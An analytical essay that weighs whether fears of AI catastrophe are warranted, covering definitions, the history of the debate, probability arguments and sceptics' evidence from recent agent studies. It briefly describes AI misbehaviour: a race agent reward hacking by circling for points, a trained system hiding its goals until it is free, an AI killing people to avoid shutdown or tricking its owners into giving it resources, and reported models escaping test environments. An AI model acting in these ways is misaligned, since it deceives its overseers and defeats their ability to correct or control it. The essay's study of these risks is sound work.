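# Is concern about catastrophic AI outcomes warranted while current systems look limited?

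## The question and the ideas it depends on

Many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), including some who run the leading companies, believe that the technology could one day kill everyone or end human control over the future. Current systems look unlikely to do either. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, observed that modern chatbots still "hallucinate", or present invented material as fact, and that they "confidently spout nonsense". Someone who has just caught a chatbot making up a book title may reasonably wonder how the technology could become so dangerous.

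The people who warn of catastrophe are mostly worried about later systems. They regard today's chatbots, and the "agents" that companies build from the same models to carry out long tasks on a computer, as a step towards machines that would out-think everyone. Their critics doubt that today's systems will lead to such machines, or that such machines would be catastrophic. The dispute is therefore largely about how to reason from existing machines to hypothetical future ones, and much of it depends on a few terms that people use loosely.

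### The terms

A catastrophic outcome is one that harms a large share of humanity. An existential catastrophe is a catastrophe in which humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its future. If an engineered pandemic killed two billion people and the survivors rebuilt, the outcome would be catastrophic but not existential.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains why "existential catastrophe" does not simply mean "extinction". She points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the worry has to be about extinction that comes too early. She also describes futures in which people survive but the loss is of a similar size, such as a world dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow, or a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns. Requiring the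 loss to be permanent causes some trouble because, as Greaves notes, an observer shortly after a takeover could not be certain that it would last. On the simplest definition, people could therefore live through an existential catastrophe without knowing that it was one.

A superintelligence is a system that is much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. A pocket calculator does not qualify, because it outperforms people only at arithmetic. The definition covers what a system can do, not whether it is conscious or how it would be built. No such system exists, and some authors reject the concept.

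Misalignment is a system's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend. A system can have aims in this sense without having feelings, just as a chess engine defends its queen and lays traps as if it wanted to win. A commentary from the Brookings think tank, *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), gives an example. Developers wanted an agent to win a computer-based race and rewarded it for collecting points, and the agent learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing. The worry is that the same kind of gap between what developers reward and what they want could arise in a system that people cannot easily switch off.

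Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. In its mildest form, programmers at an AI company use a model to write code faster. In its most extreme form, AI systems do all the research themselves, and each generation builds the next faster than people could have. Much of the disagreement about how suddenly superintelligence might arrive is about how close AI research will get to the extreme form.

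Researchers often measure progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A task's length is the time it would take a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes. Its 80% horizon will normally be shorter, because it reaches that success rate only on easier tasks.

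To judge how likely an event is, forecasters look at how often it happened in similar past cases. Those cases are the reference class, and the frequency is the base rate. For example, an insurer can estimate the chance that a house will burn down this year from the share of similar houses that burned in earlier years. AI has no obvious reference class. Grouping it with electricity and the steam engine gives a base rate of zero for human extinction, while grouping it with the arrival of a more intelligent species in another species' habitat gives a much more worrying figure.

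Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Take a 1% chance of losing £100,000 and a 99% chance of losing nothing:

0.01 × (−£100,000) + 0.99 × £0 = −£1,000

By this measure, paying £500 to remove the danger entirely is worthwhile. The calculation gives strange results when the possible loss is the whole human future. Greaves remarks that even a tiny reduction in the probability of such a loss could plausibly score very highly. But the calculation needs an initial probability, and the parties disagree about whether anyone has one.

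### A short history of the dispute

The idea is much older than chatbots. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good guessed that it would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is a fair description of the artificial neural networks behind today's systems.

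Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote the passage that matters most for the later debate in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, this machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Brookings ends its quotation there, but Good went on to call the machine the last invention that people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and nearly all of later writers' fears are about that condition failing.

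Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, devoted a book to the problem, *Superintelligence* (2014). He compared humanity's possible position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on anything gorillas do. People do have the advantage of moving first, and much of the book is about whether they could arrange the starting conditions so as to survive an intelligence explosion. The book also contains what became the standard illustration of misalignment, in which a superintelligent system has the single goal of making paper clips. The system takes resources from everything else to make more of them, and it treats people who try to stop it as a threat to the goal.

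In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement is so short that signing it committed no one to a probability, a date or a particular policy, which probably helps explain how so many people could agree to it.

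Two publications in April 2025 then presented opposing views. "AI 2027", from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, described a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. In one of its two endings, a superintelligence kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, treated AI as comparable to electricity or the internet.

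That September, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, published the starkest statement of the danger, "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies". They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, everyone on Earth will die, and that tests on weaker systems cannot give enough assurance beforehand. Kraus notes that they spend little time on when this might happen. They want governments to stop all research that could lead to superintelligence.

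In 2026 the argument reached people who had never heard of these works. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that his post, which accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laboratories and governments to "pace" the most advanced work. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence.

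The replies came quickly too. Franzen himself worried less about AI killing humanity than about some people using it to oppress and kill others. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of "AI 2027", challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker, a sceptic about such scenarios since at least 2018, to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined and instead answered him at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). By then the two sides could hardly agree on what AI agents were. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* gives the rival descriptions, one of fast-improving independent intelligences that threaten human existence and the other of "overhyped enterprise software".

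### Three questions that run together

The quarrel is hard to follow partly because people who seem to be contradicting one another are often answering different questions. At least three are in play:

- How likely is catastrophe?
- What do present systems tell us about later ones?
- What should be done when neither is known?

The likelihood question attracts the most attention because people answer it with numbers. A person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe is half-jokingly called p(doom). These figures are often less comparable than they look. Hubinger's "over 10%" is for human extinction within ten years. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction. Aaron Scher of MIRI, speaking in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), cited a survey of AI researchers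 in which the median view was "something like a 10% chance" that AI kills everyone "if we keep building it", so that figure depends on what people decide to do. A person could accept all these numbers without contradiction, and two people could mean quite different things by the same number.

Chatbot mistakes bear on the question about present and later systems. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they do not fear any system that currently exists, so a list of elementary mistakes contradicts them only if the mistakes reveal something that will persist in more capable successors. A similar condition applies to alarming news. TVW mentions reports of advanced models that broke out of their test environments and hacked into real companies. That is a problem today for the companies, but it is evidence about superintelligence only if the behaviour, or whatever causes it, is likely to carry over.

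People who broadly share a fear of AI catastrophe can still disagree about what to do. Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, puts his own p(doom) below 25% and favours gradual measures such as keeping AI companies honest and studying how models form goals. He guesses that MIRI's figure is around 95 to 99%, and MIRI wants research on AI capabilities to stop at once. These policies differ partly because the estimates differ, and partly because of a disagreement about whether there will be a clear warning in time to act and about the consequences of delay. Brookings accepted in July 2025 that building superintelligence before solving misalignment would be extremely risky, but concluded that other AI harms should come first because superintelligence seemed remote. That conclusion rested on a judgement about the AI agents of mid-2025, so a change in the agents could overturn it even if Brookings's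 values stayed the same.

People easily slip from one question about AI risk to another. Axios explains that inside a laboratory, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. People outside hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety give a 10% chance of a crash, and almost nobody would board that plane. They have moved from a rough estimate of likelihood to a judgment about what risk is tolerable. Sceptics make a similar move in the other direction. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the risk of an AI takeover overblown and says that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger". He is ranking dangers there, and a danger that ranks second can still be large.

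Most participants in the debate hold something close to one of three views. Some think that uncertainty about smarter-than-human systems is itself a reason to take the worst outcomes seriously, and to act before anyone builds such a system. Others think the limits of present systems show that these fears are overblown. Those who hold the normal-technology view think AI will be powerful but will spread slowly through society, as earlier technologies did, and that people can remain in control of it.

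## The case that uncertainty is a reason for concern

People can take AI catastrophe seriously without expecting it to happen. The philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) gives a deliberately minimal argument for doing so in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, which responds to other philosophers who confidently dismiss AI risk. He often couldn't tell whether they thought the risk was negligible or thought people should ignore a non-negligible risk. Both positions seem unreasonable to him.

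### Chappell's argument, premise by premise

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Humanity will build superintelligence eventually, and nobody can be confident that this is more than a decade away.
2. Nobody can be confident that humanity would survive for long afterwards.
3. A credible near-term risk of extinction, or of people losing control, calls for urgent research and for spending on precautions.
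4. So AI risk calls for urgent research and precautions.

Chappell says that nothing makes superintelligence impossible in principle, and that people shouldn't assume society or politics will automatically prevent it. He thinks reasonable uncertainty leaves at least a 1% chance of it arriving within five years. Accepting that estimate doesn't require believing that superintelligence will eventually arrive, since even someone who suspects it is impossible could give it a 1% chance.

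Chappell's claim about survival is also fairly modest. He says that nobody is in a position to be confident that superintelligence wouldn't kill everyone, not that it probably would. He doesn't assume a sudden leap in ability, because he thinks people could also lose control gradually.

The 1% is the chance that superintelligence is built, not the chance of catastrophe. If superintelligence had a one in ten chance of ending in disaster, the overall chance of disaster from it would be 0.1%. Chappell thinks a 1% chance of building something humanity might not survive easily justifies research and precautions, though he leaves open what the precautions should be.

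An AI researcher who commented on the argument thought that even 1% was far too high. The researcher reasoned that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so each decade should start with a tiny probability, and only strong evidence should raise it.

Justifying a probability far below 1% that superintelligence will arrive in a given decade is harder than it sounds. If it were certain to arrive within the next thousand years and every decade were equally likely, each decade would get 1%. To get far below that, a researcher has to spread the arrival over many thousands of years or think that it will probably never come.

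Chappell replied that superintelligence is much more likely in a decade that has already seen surprising progress, and in which a fair number of experts think more such progress could lead to it. He suggested imagining a list, made at the end of history, of the hundred greatest breakthrough periods in computer science before superintelligence, and he could not believe that the present would be missing from it. If one of those hundred periods leads to superintelligence, and the present is as good a candidate as the others, there is a 1% chance that it is the present one.

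The researcher answered with the example of Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, could do. Computing seemed to be moving very fast then too, but ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, was still a century away. Chappell thinks that Lovelace's contemporaries should have taken seriously the chance that rapid progress would continue, while being about 99% sure that it would soon hit an obstacle. He has a point, because events given a 1% chance should fail to happen 99 times in 100, so one such case is little evidence against the forecast.

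The researcher could still be right that present methods don't lead to superintelligence at all, in which case recent progress is no sign that it is close. But if there is a 10% chance that the researcher is wrong about this, and a 10% chance of superintelligence within the decade if so, then the overall chance of superintelligence within the decade is at least 1%.

The researcher also objected to the conclusion, arguing that even at a 1% risk, AI safety would be a poor use of charitable money, because companies and governments already take the risk seriously and nobody can study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist. Chappell can accept the first point, which concerns where a donor's next pound should go. The second is more of a problem for him, because if work on today's systems reveals nothing about later ones, some of the research he wants would be useless, however large the risk.

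Another commenter put the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at one in ten million, and agreed that some research and precaution made sense but did not agree that either was urgent. This is a coherent reply to Chappell, but it requires remarkable confidence. If there is a 1% chance of superintelligence in the decade, the chance that it then kills everyone within the decade would have to be no more than one in 100,000.

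### Cowen, Alexander and the alien starship

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, drew almost the opposite lesson from the same ignorance. *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (The Free Press, 2023), first published on his blog, Marginal Revolution, argues that nobody had any real idea what the printing press would bring when it was new. It made the scientific revolution possible, but it also helped bring about Europe's wars of religion and the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Cowen thinks that nobody can predict the medium-term or long-term effects of changes this large. He therefore refuses to debate the pessimists scenario by scenario and recommends "radical agnosticism", by which he means treating every specific scenario as pretty unlikely.

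He also has an explanation for why thoughtful people argue themselves into expecting doom. Destroying things is easier than creating them, so a story in which everything ends is easier to tell than one in which AI goes well, which would depend on millions of people adjusting in ways that nobody can write down beforehand. He thinks that the longer people spend imagining futures from scratch, the gloomier they will get, whatever the real odds are. This seems like a real bias and a good reason to distrust a forecast that rests on how easily someone can imagine the disaster, but it doesn't show that the disaster is unlikely.

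Scott Alexander criticized the essay within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* ("MR" is Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to conclude that things will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. Alexander asks readers to imagine astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, and few people would find that reassuring.

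Alexander then considers what a better version of Cowen's argument might be. Cowen might mean that inventions have never killed everyone before, but Alexander replies that other choices of past cases give much more worrying base rates. Or Cowen might mean that extinction is just one possibility out of a hundred, and so has a 1% chance. Alexander applies this reasoning to the starship. The aliens could be scientists, missionaries, or traders who want uranium for their reactor, or they could have died long ago and left an empty hull. If each possibility gets equal probability, anyone can make the starship seem safer by thinking up more harmless stories. Alexander adds one in which the aliens' religion requires them to give gingerbread cookies to one civilisation every 555 galactic years, which obviously shouldn't count for as much as "the aliens want to study us".

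Another problem with counting scenarios is that many different ones can end in extinction. An AI could kill everyone while pursuing some pointless goal, to stop people from switching it off, or because a murderer asked for its help. Each scenario may be unlikely, but their probabilities add up, so Cowen's agnosticism about specific scenarios doesn't make extinction itself unlikely.

Alexander's last guess was that Cowen was treating an unproven danger as if its probability were zero. He compares this to the start of the coronavirus pandemic. By his account, doctors found no studies on whether the virus spread between people and announced that there was "no evidence" that it did, although there was also no evidence that it didn't. People can learn very little from a lack of evidence when nobody has looked for any, and they still have to make a best guess.

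All this counts against inferring "it will be fine" from "nobody knows", but Cowen argued more than that, and Alexander doesn't quote what is probably his best passage. In it, Cowen expects people to ask whether they would board an aeroplane if they were radically uncertain whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option. Americans have lived through an unusual period of physical safety and slow technological change, and he thinks this period is ending whatever anyone does about AI. Rejecting AI would also lead to an unknown future, possibly without any benefit in return. He adds that AI could help with other existential risks, and that waiting might let China take the lead.

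That is a fair reply to anyone who compares AI with a safe and stable present. But two uncertain options needn't be equally dangerous, and Cowen doesn't show that these two are. He also says in the same essay that the good from radical technological change will considerably outweigh the bad, which looks a lot like the kind of forecast he says no one can make.

Cowen and Chappell are closer on safety work than their exchange suggests. Cowen supports research on preventing misalignment and has funded some of it through the grant programme Emergent Ventures. He mostly objects to stopping or slowing AI. According to his episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he thinks the worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to empower the state. The blog post *Tyler Cowen* quotes him telling the magazine The Point that he has "never been convinced" that AI will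 destroy the world. Someone could agree with that and still see a 10% chance that it will, and Chappell's argument requires a much smaller chance than that.

Alexander had asked for a specific case in place of an appeal to ignorance, and some sceptics had one. *AI risks* (2023), a blog post written that same week, distinguishes things that are dangerous on their own, such as hippos and smallpox, from things that are dangerous only when people use them badly, such as knives and opiates. Computers had become vastly cleverer over the author's lifetime without showing any sign of moving from the second group to the first, so the author saw no reason to expect them to. This is a better argument than "nobody knows" because it rests on something people can observe, but new observations can also make it out of date. Recent reports of AI agents breaking out of their test environments are at least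 the sort of sign that the author couldn't find in March 2023.

### Combining several theories

A person who is unsure how AI will turn out can still get to a number by averaging over the theories they take seriously. Suppose someone gives 20% weight to a theory on which superintelligence arrives soon and is hard to control, with a 30% risk of catastrophe. They give 50% to a theory on which people mostly keep AI in check, with a 1% risk. The remaining 30% goes to a theory on which nothing that dangerous is possible. The overall risk is each theory's risk multiplied by its weight, added up:

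0.20 × 30% + 0.50 × 1% + 0.30 × 0% = 6% + 0.5% + 0% = 6.5%

This person is 80% sure that the alarming theory is wrong, but their total is still 6.5%, and nearly all of it comes from that theory. To get the total below 1% while keeping the middle theory at 50%, they would have to be more than 98% sure that the alarming theory is wrong.

Uncertainty also lowers near-certain forecasts of disaster. If someone gives a 30% chance to a theory on which AI poses no risk, their overall probability of catastrophe can't exceed 70%, even if catastrophe is certain under every other theory. A forecast of 95%, the low end of Alexander's guess about MIRI's view, leaves at most 5% for all the theories on which AI is harmless.

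The obvious weakness is that people need reasons for the weights they give each theory, and averaging doesn't supply them. If the person in the example moved 20 percentage points of weight from the harmless theory to the alarming one, the answer would nearly double, to 12.5%. Anybody can also make up a theory on which AI kills everyone within a week, and it would be unreasonable to give that theory 10% just because nobody can strictly rule it out.

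Alexander suggests answering 50% when you have no reason to favor either answer, as when someone asks "are bloxors greeblic?" and the words mean nothing to you. Anyone who gives a different number is no longer relying on pure uncertainty and needs to give an argument.

The 50% figure depends on dividing the possibilities into two. An even split between "AI kills everyone" and "AI doesn't kill everyone" gives extinction 50%, but an even split among "AI kills everyone", "people survive but lose control" and "people survive and keep control" gives it 33%. Total ignorance provides no reason to prefer either division. Alexander himself objected, in the starship case, that scenarios can't get equal shares when some are much more specific than others. The same objection applies here, because "everyone dies" is a good deal more specific than "something else happens".

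So total uncertainty doesn't justify a probability of 50% any more than it justifies zero. People also aren't totally ignorant about AI, as they are about bloxors. In the 2023 post, Alexander put the chance of extinction at 33%, somewhat higher than his more recent estimate, and said he reached that figure by thinking about the question a lot.

### Would superhuman ability lead to catastrophe?

Much of that thinking has to be about what happens after someone builds a superhuman system. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looks for flaws in this part of the argument ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). She reconstructs the basic case in three parts and objects to each: superhuman systems will probably be goal-directed, their goals will probably be terrible for people, and they will be able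 to take control.

Goal-directed systems are frightening when they always do whatever best serves their goal. Such a system has a reason to control everything, because almost anything might help. But Grace points out that a system can reliably achieve a result without working this way. She imagines a household robot built from a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It might keep a house tidy for years without ever looking for strange new ways to make houses tidier. If such single-minded systems as the first kind tend to cause havoc, most customers would presumably prefer something closer to the robot.

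The best reply is that goals are useful, because a system that can work out how to reach an objective saves its owner the trouble of planning. Grace agrees that companies will probably build more of this ability than is good for society, since other people bear some of the harm. In 2022 she described a possible future in which customers mostly wanted systems that turn an input into an output. That future looks less likely now that companies sell agents that carry out long tasks. Her distinction still holds, though, because an agent can finish a long task without having the goal of controlling everything.

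Grace says developers don't have to give a system perfect values, because people manage even though their own values differ. The question is how close a system's values must be to human ones. Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile, so that leaving out a single component, such as boredom, could produce a future in which the same pleasant moment repeats forever. Grace compares this to calling faces fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. But image generators trained on real faces almost never leave out the nose, and a system that learned values from examples might reproduce them about as accurately.

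This helps only if the system adopts the values it has learned. Grace acknowledges that training could produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goals until it is free to pursue its own, which could be almost anything. Such a system might know exactly what people value without sharing those values.

She also notes that only long-term goals give a system much reason to seize power. A player who cares about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend that time building a fortune to invest in better chess. People rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so companies may not have much reason to build systems that do. But a goal that takes several years might be long-term enough to cause trouble.

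Grace thinks that people overrate individual intelligence as a source of power. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who struggles all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from living in a society that has saved and shared discoveries for a very long time. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann among them. So a single machine that is a bit smarter than a person shouldn't be able to outdo all of society.

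Grace herself replies that AI systems can read much of what humanity has written down, and would probably be better than people at coordinating with one another. Companies can also run many copies of the same system, so humanity might be competing with something more like a society of machines than a single clever machine.

She also doubts that the cleverer side usually wins. Elephants don't rule over gnats, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. An AI system would start without money, allies or legal rights, and people would have good reason not to trust it. A comment on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* argues in reply that a superintelligence could secretly rent out its services or trick its owners into giving it resources, and that people will trade with it unless it is obviously a villain. This seems plausible for a system far beyond human ability,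 but less so for one only slightly ahead, especially if its owners are watching for such behavior.

Even a system that could take over might not try. Grace says that she wants romance but has never thought ruling the universe would be a sensible way to get it, because it is extremely hard. It would presumably be easier for a superintelligence, but nobody knows how much easier, so nobody knows whether a takeover would be a sensible way for it to get what it wants.

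Grace's last objection is that the argument seems to apply to corporations as well. A large corporation has goals that differ somewhat from humanity's, and it can do things that no individual can. Yet hardly anyone expects corporations to wipe out the human race. Defenders will say that corporations consist of people, who can refuse to go along with something monstrous. Grace answers that the argument then has to include this point. That's fair, and I think most defenders could do so by adding that a superintelligence might not need people's cooperation.

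Some of these objections are also weaker if a person supplies the bad goal, because the system then doesn't need ambitions of its own. Michael Nielsen illustrates this in *ASI existential risk* by imagining a member of a doomsday cult who asks an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to design a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola and evades known vaccine techniques. Companies already train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, with some success, but in a world with many superintelligent systems, those refusals would have to hold nearly everywhere.

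### Concern and near-certainty

Grace concluded that existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern" because enough of the uncertainties could resolve in the dangerous direction. She didn't see how anyone could conclude that an existential catastrophe was overwhelmingly likely.

Her objections weaken the case for near-certainty much more than the case for concern, as a rough calculation shows. Her version of the basic case has three steps, and catastrophe by that route requires all of them. If each step has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the total is 12.5%. For the total to reach 95%, each step would need a probability of about 98%, so one good objection to any step would bring the total well below that. For the total to fall below 1%, the average step would have to drop to about 21%. The calculation also leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as Nielsen's cultist.

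Chappell's argument requires only that nobody can responsibly be confident of a good result, so it doesn't support the claim that catastrophe is nearly certain. To defend that claim, Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that every hopeful possibility fails, and part of their case is that humanity would get only one try. Chappell's argument supports research and some precautions, but it doesn't by itself support a ban on superintelligence, because the case for a ban also depends on its downsides and whether it would work.

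Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's now-closed Future of Humanity Institute, held the modest view but not the strong one. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he said he no longer found the central argument of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* very compelling. He still regarded AI safety and governance as high-priority research areas.

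## The case that present limits show the fears to be overblown

Chappell's argument needs only a 1% chance that superintelligence arrives within a few years. Many sceptics think even that is too high, because they believe today's systems have faults that making them larger won't fix. Some also think these faults mean any real danger is too far off to plan for, or that machines that make such silly mistakes couldn't threaten anyone.

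### What the sceptics think is missing

Yann LeCun holds the best-known version of this view. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn mostly by predicting the next word in text, and LeCun doesn't believe that bigger models of this kind will reach human-level intelligence. He likes to compare them with house cats. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* relays a 2024 interview in which he said that cats have a mental model of the physical world, a lasting memory and some ability to reason and plan, and that the models have none of these. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes his remarks at a Paris event in February 2025, where he said that researchers need systems that learn how the world works from sensory input such as video and can use this knowledge to plan.

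LeCun also argues that such fears are premature. In May 2024 a researcher leaving OpenAI warned that people urgently needed to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. LeCun answered, in a post that Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun* reproduces, that they first needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a cat. He compared the warning to a 1925 demand for urgent control of aircraft that would carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at near the speed of sound. Nobody could have made long-haul jets safe before the turbojet existed. Engineers later made them safe through decades of refinement, and LeCun expects the same to happen with AI.

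Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has made a related argument for years, notably in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). He thinks neural networks are good at recognising patterns like those in their training data but unreliable in unusual cases. More training data makes fewer cases unusual, but some always remain. He therefore expects real progress to require combining neural networks with an older kind of AI that handles symbols by explicit rules, as people do in algebra.

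In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, blames four assumptions for AI researchers' frequent over-optimism. People assume that success on a narrow task is progress towards general intelligence, and that whatever is easy for humans will be easy for machines. They give programs and tests names like "reading comprehension" and then assume the programs have the abilities named. They also treat intelligence as purely a matter of the brain, separate from bodies, emotions and culture. If she is right that this last assumption is mistaken, it is a problem for Bostrom's picture of a superintelligence that is brilliant at everything and still cares only about paper clips.

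Mitchell's first assumption is what the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, called the first-step fallacy. When a program does a small part of what humans can do, people conclude that more of the same work will achieve the rest. Dreyfus liked his brother Stuart's comparison to the first monkey to climb a tree claiming that it had made progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey is higher than before, but it can't reach the moon by climbing taller trees.

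The comparison is a good warning against assuming that progress will continue, but it doesn't show whether AI is in the monkey's position. The Wright brothers' first powered flight was shorter than the wingspan of a jumbo jet, yet it was a first step towards the jumbo jet. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at what present systems can't do and why.

### Limits that remained in 2026

Sceptics need recent evidence, because new models have passed many of the tests on older lists of AI failures. The most detailed recent evidence in their favour comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The usual tests of AI research ability have a score that a computer can check, such as how fast a model trains, but much real research can't be scored this way because somebody has to decide which ideas are worth testing and when to give up on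 them.

The team took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when tables of data no longer resemble the data a model was trained on. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 worth of model use, computing power for experiments and full access to the web. It couldn't look up the answer, because nobody had published one. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

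The two papers received scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, meaning "reject" and "strong reject". Yet the agents had done all of the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question about this, though, had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' early ideas also resembled the human authors' early ones.

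Poor judgement hurt the agents' work. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploring approaches but settled on one after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, on weak evidence. With 110 hours left, it decided to write a paper claiming that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". A separate copy of the model reviewed the drafts over fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

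Two papers are a tiny sample, and the markers knew that an AI had written them. The study's leaders include Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology". Kirgis and colleagues say that some team members' doubts about runaway superintelligence could have affected the design. The team repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which managed its budget badly in a new way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days, and also failed to produce a novel contribution. They couldn't properly test Anthropic's Fable 5, a stronger model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research.

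Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, sees a similar gap in data from inside OpenAI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he writes that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than "AI 2027" or extrapolations from public tests would predict. He thinks public tests favour tidy tasks, because a computer must be able to mark them, while real work is messy. In an earlier post, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated that the loop in which AI improves AI would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

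On the other side, Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes a report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in the company's progress, though it relied on data that outsiders can't check. This is compatible with Naam's finding, which is about how long a task AI can finish by itself. AI could still speed up a laboratory a good deal by doing thousands of short tasks for people who handle the rest.

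In ordinary programming, AI tools have increased coding activity much more than the amount of software released. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier. Developers who used all the tools, including agents that work unsupervised, saved 180% more sets of changes to their code, but worked on only 50% more projects and released 30% more software. More new apps appeared in online stores, but people's total use of new apps did not go up in any of the four stores studied.

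The authors explain this by saying that code and human effort are poor substitutes. Somebody still has to review the code and decide what to release. They put the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, at 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. If code and human effort had equal weight, which is an assumption made here only to keep the arithmetic simple, the standard formula would be:

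output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

One unit of code and one unit of human work produce one unit of output. Doubling only the code raises output by just 21%, and unlimited code raises it by just 26%, because the people can't keep up.

This is a limit on how much AI tools had achieved by early 2026, and much of it comes from the people around them. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that it could loosen if AI starts to produce code that needs less review, or takes over the later stages itself. The limit is weaker evidence of how clever the systems are than the failed research papers are.

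The limits are real, but people draw different conclusions from them. Some conclude that the limits are inherent in the method and will last. Others say only that the danger is too distant to work on now, or that a system that fails at simple things can't be dangerous. Each conclusion needs a further premise, and someone could accept one and reject the others.

### Will the limits last?

The usual reply to sceptics is that they should explain why more computing power, new training methods or added tools won't remove the faults in today's systems, rather than just point out that the faults exist.

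LeCun argues that text alone can't teach a system how the physical world works. This is a reason to expect language models to fall short, but he is trying to build a different kind of system. Currin (2024), in *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*, reports on a lecture in which LeCun described how machines could reach human-level intelligence with abilities such as memory, planning and common sense. Someone who believes him about language models should expect superintelligence to come later and from a different design, but still needs a reason to think that design would be safe.

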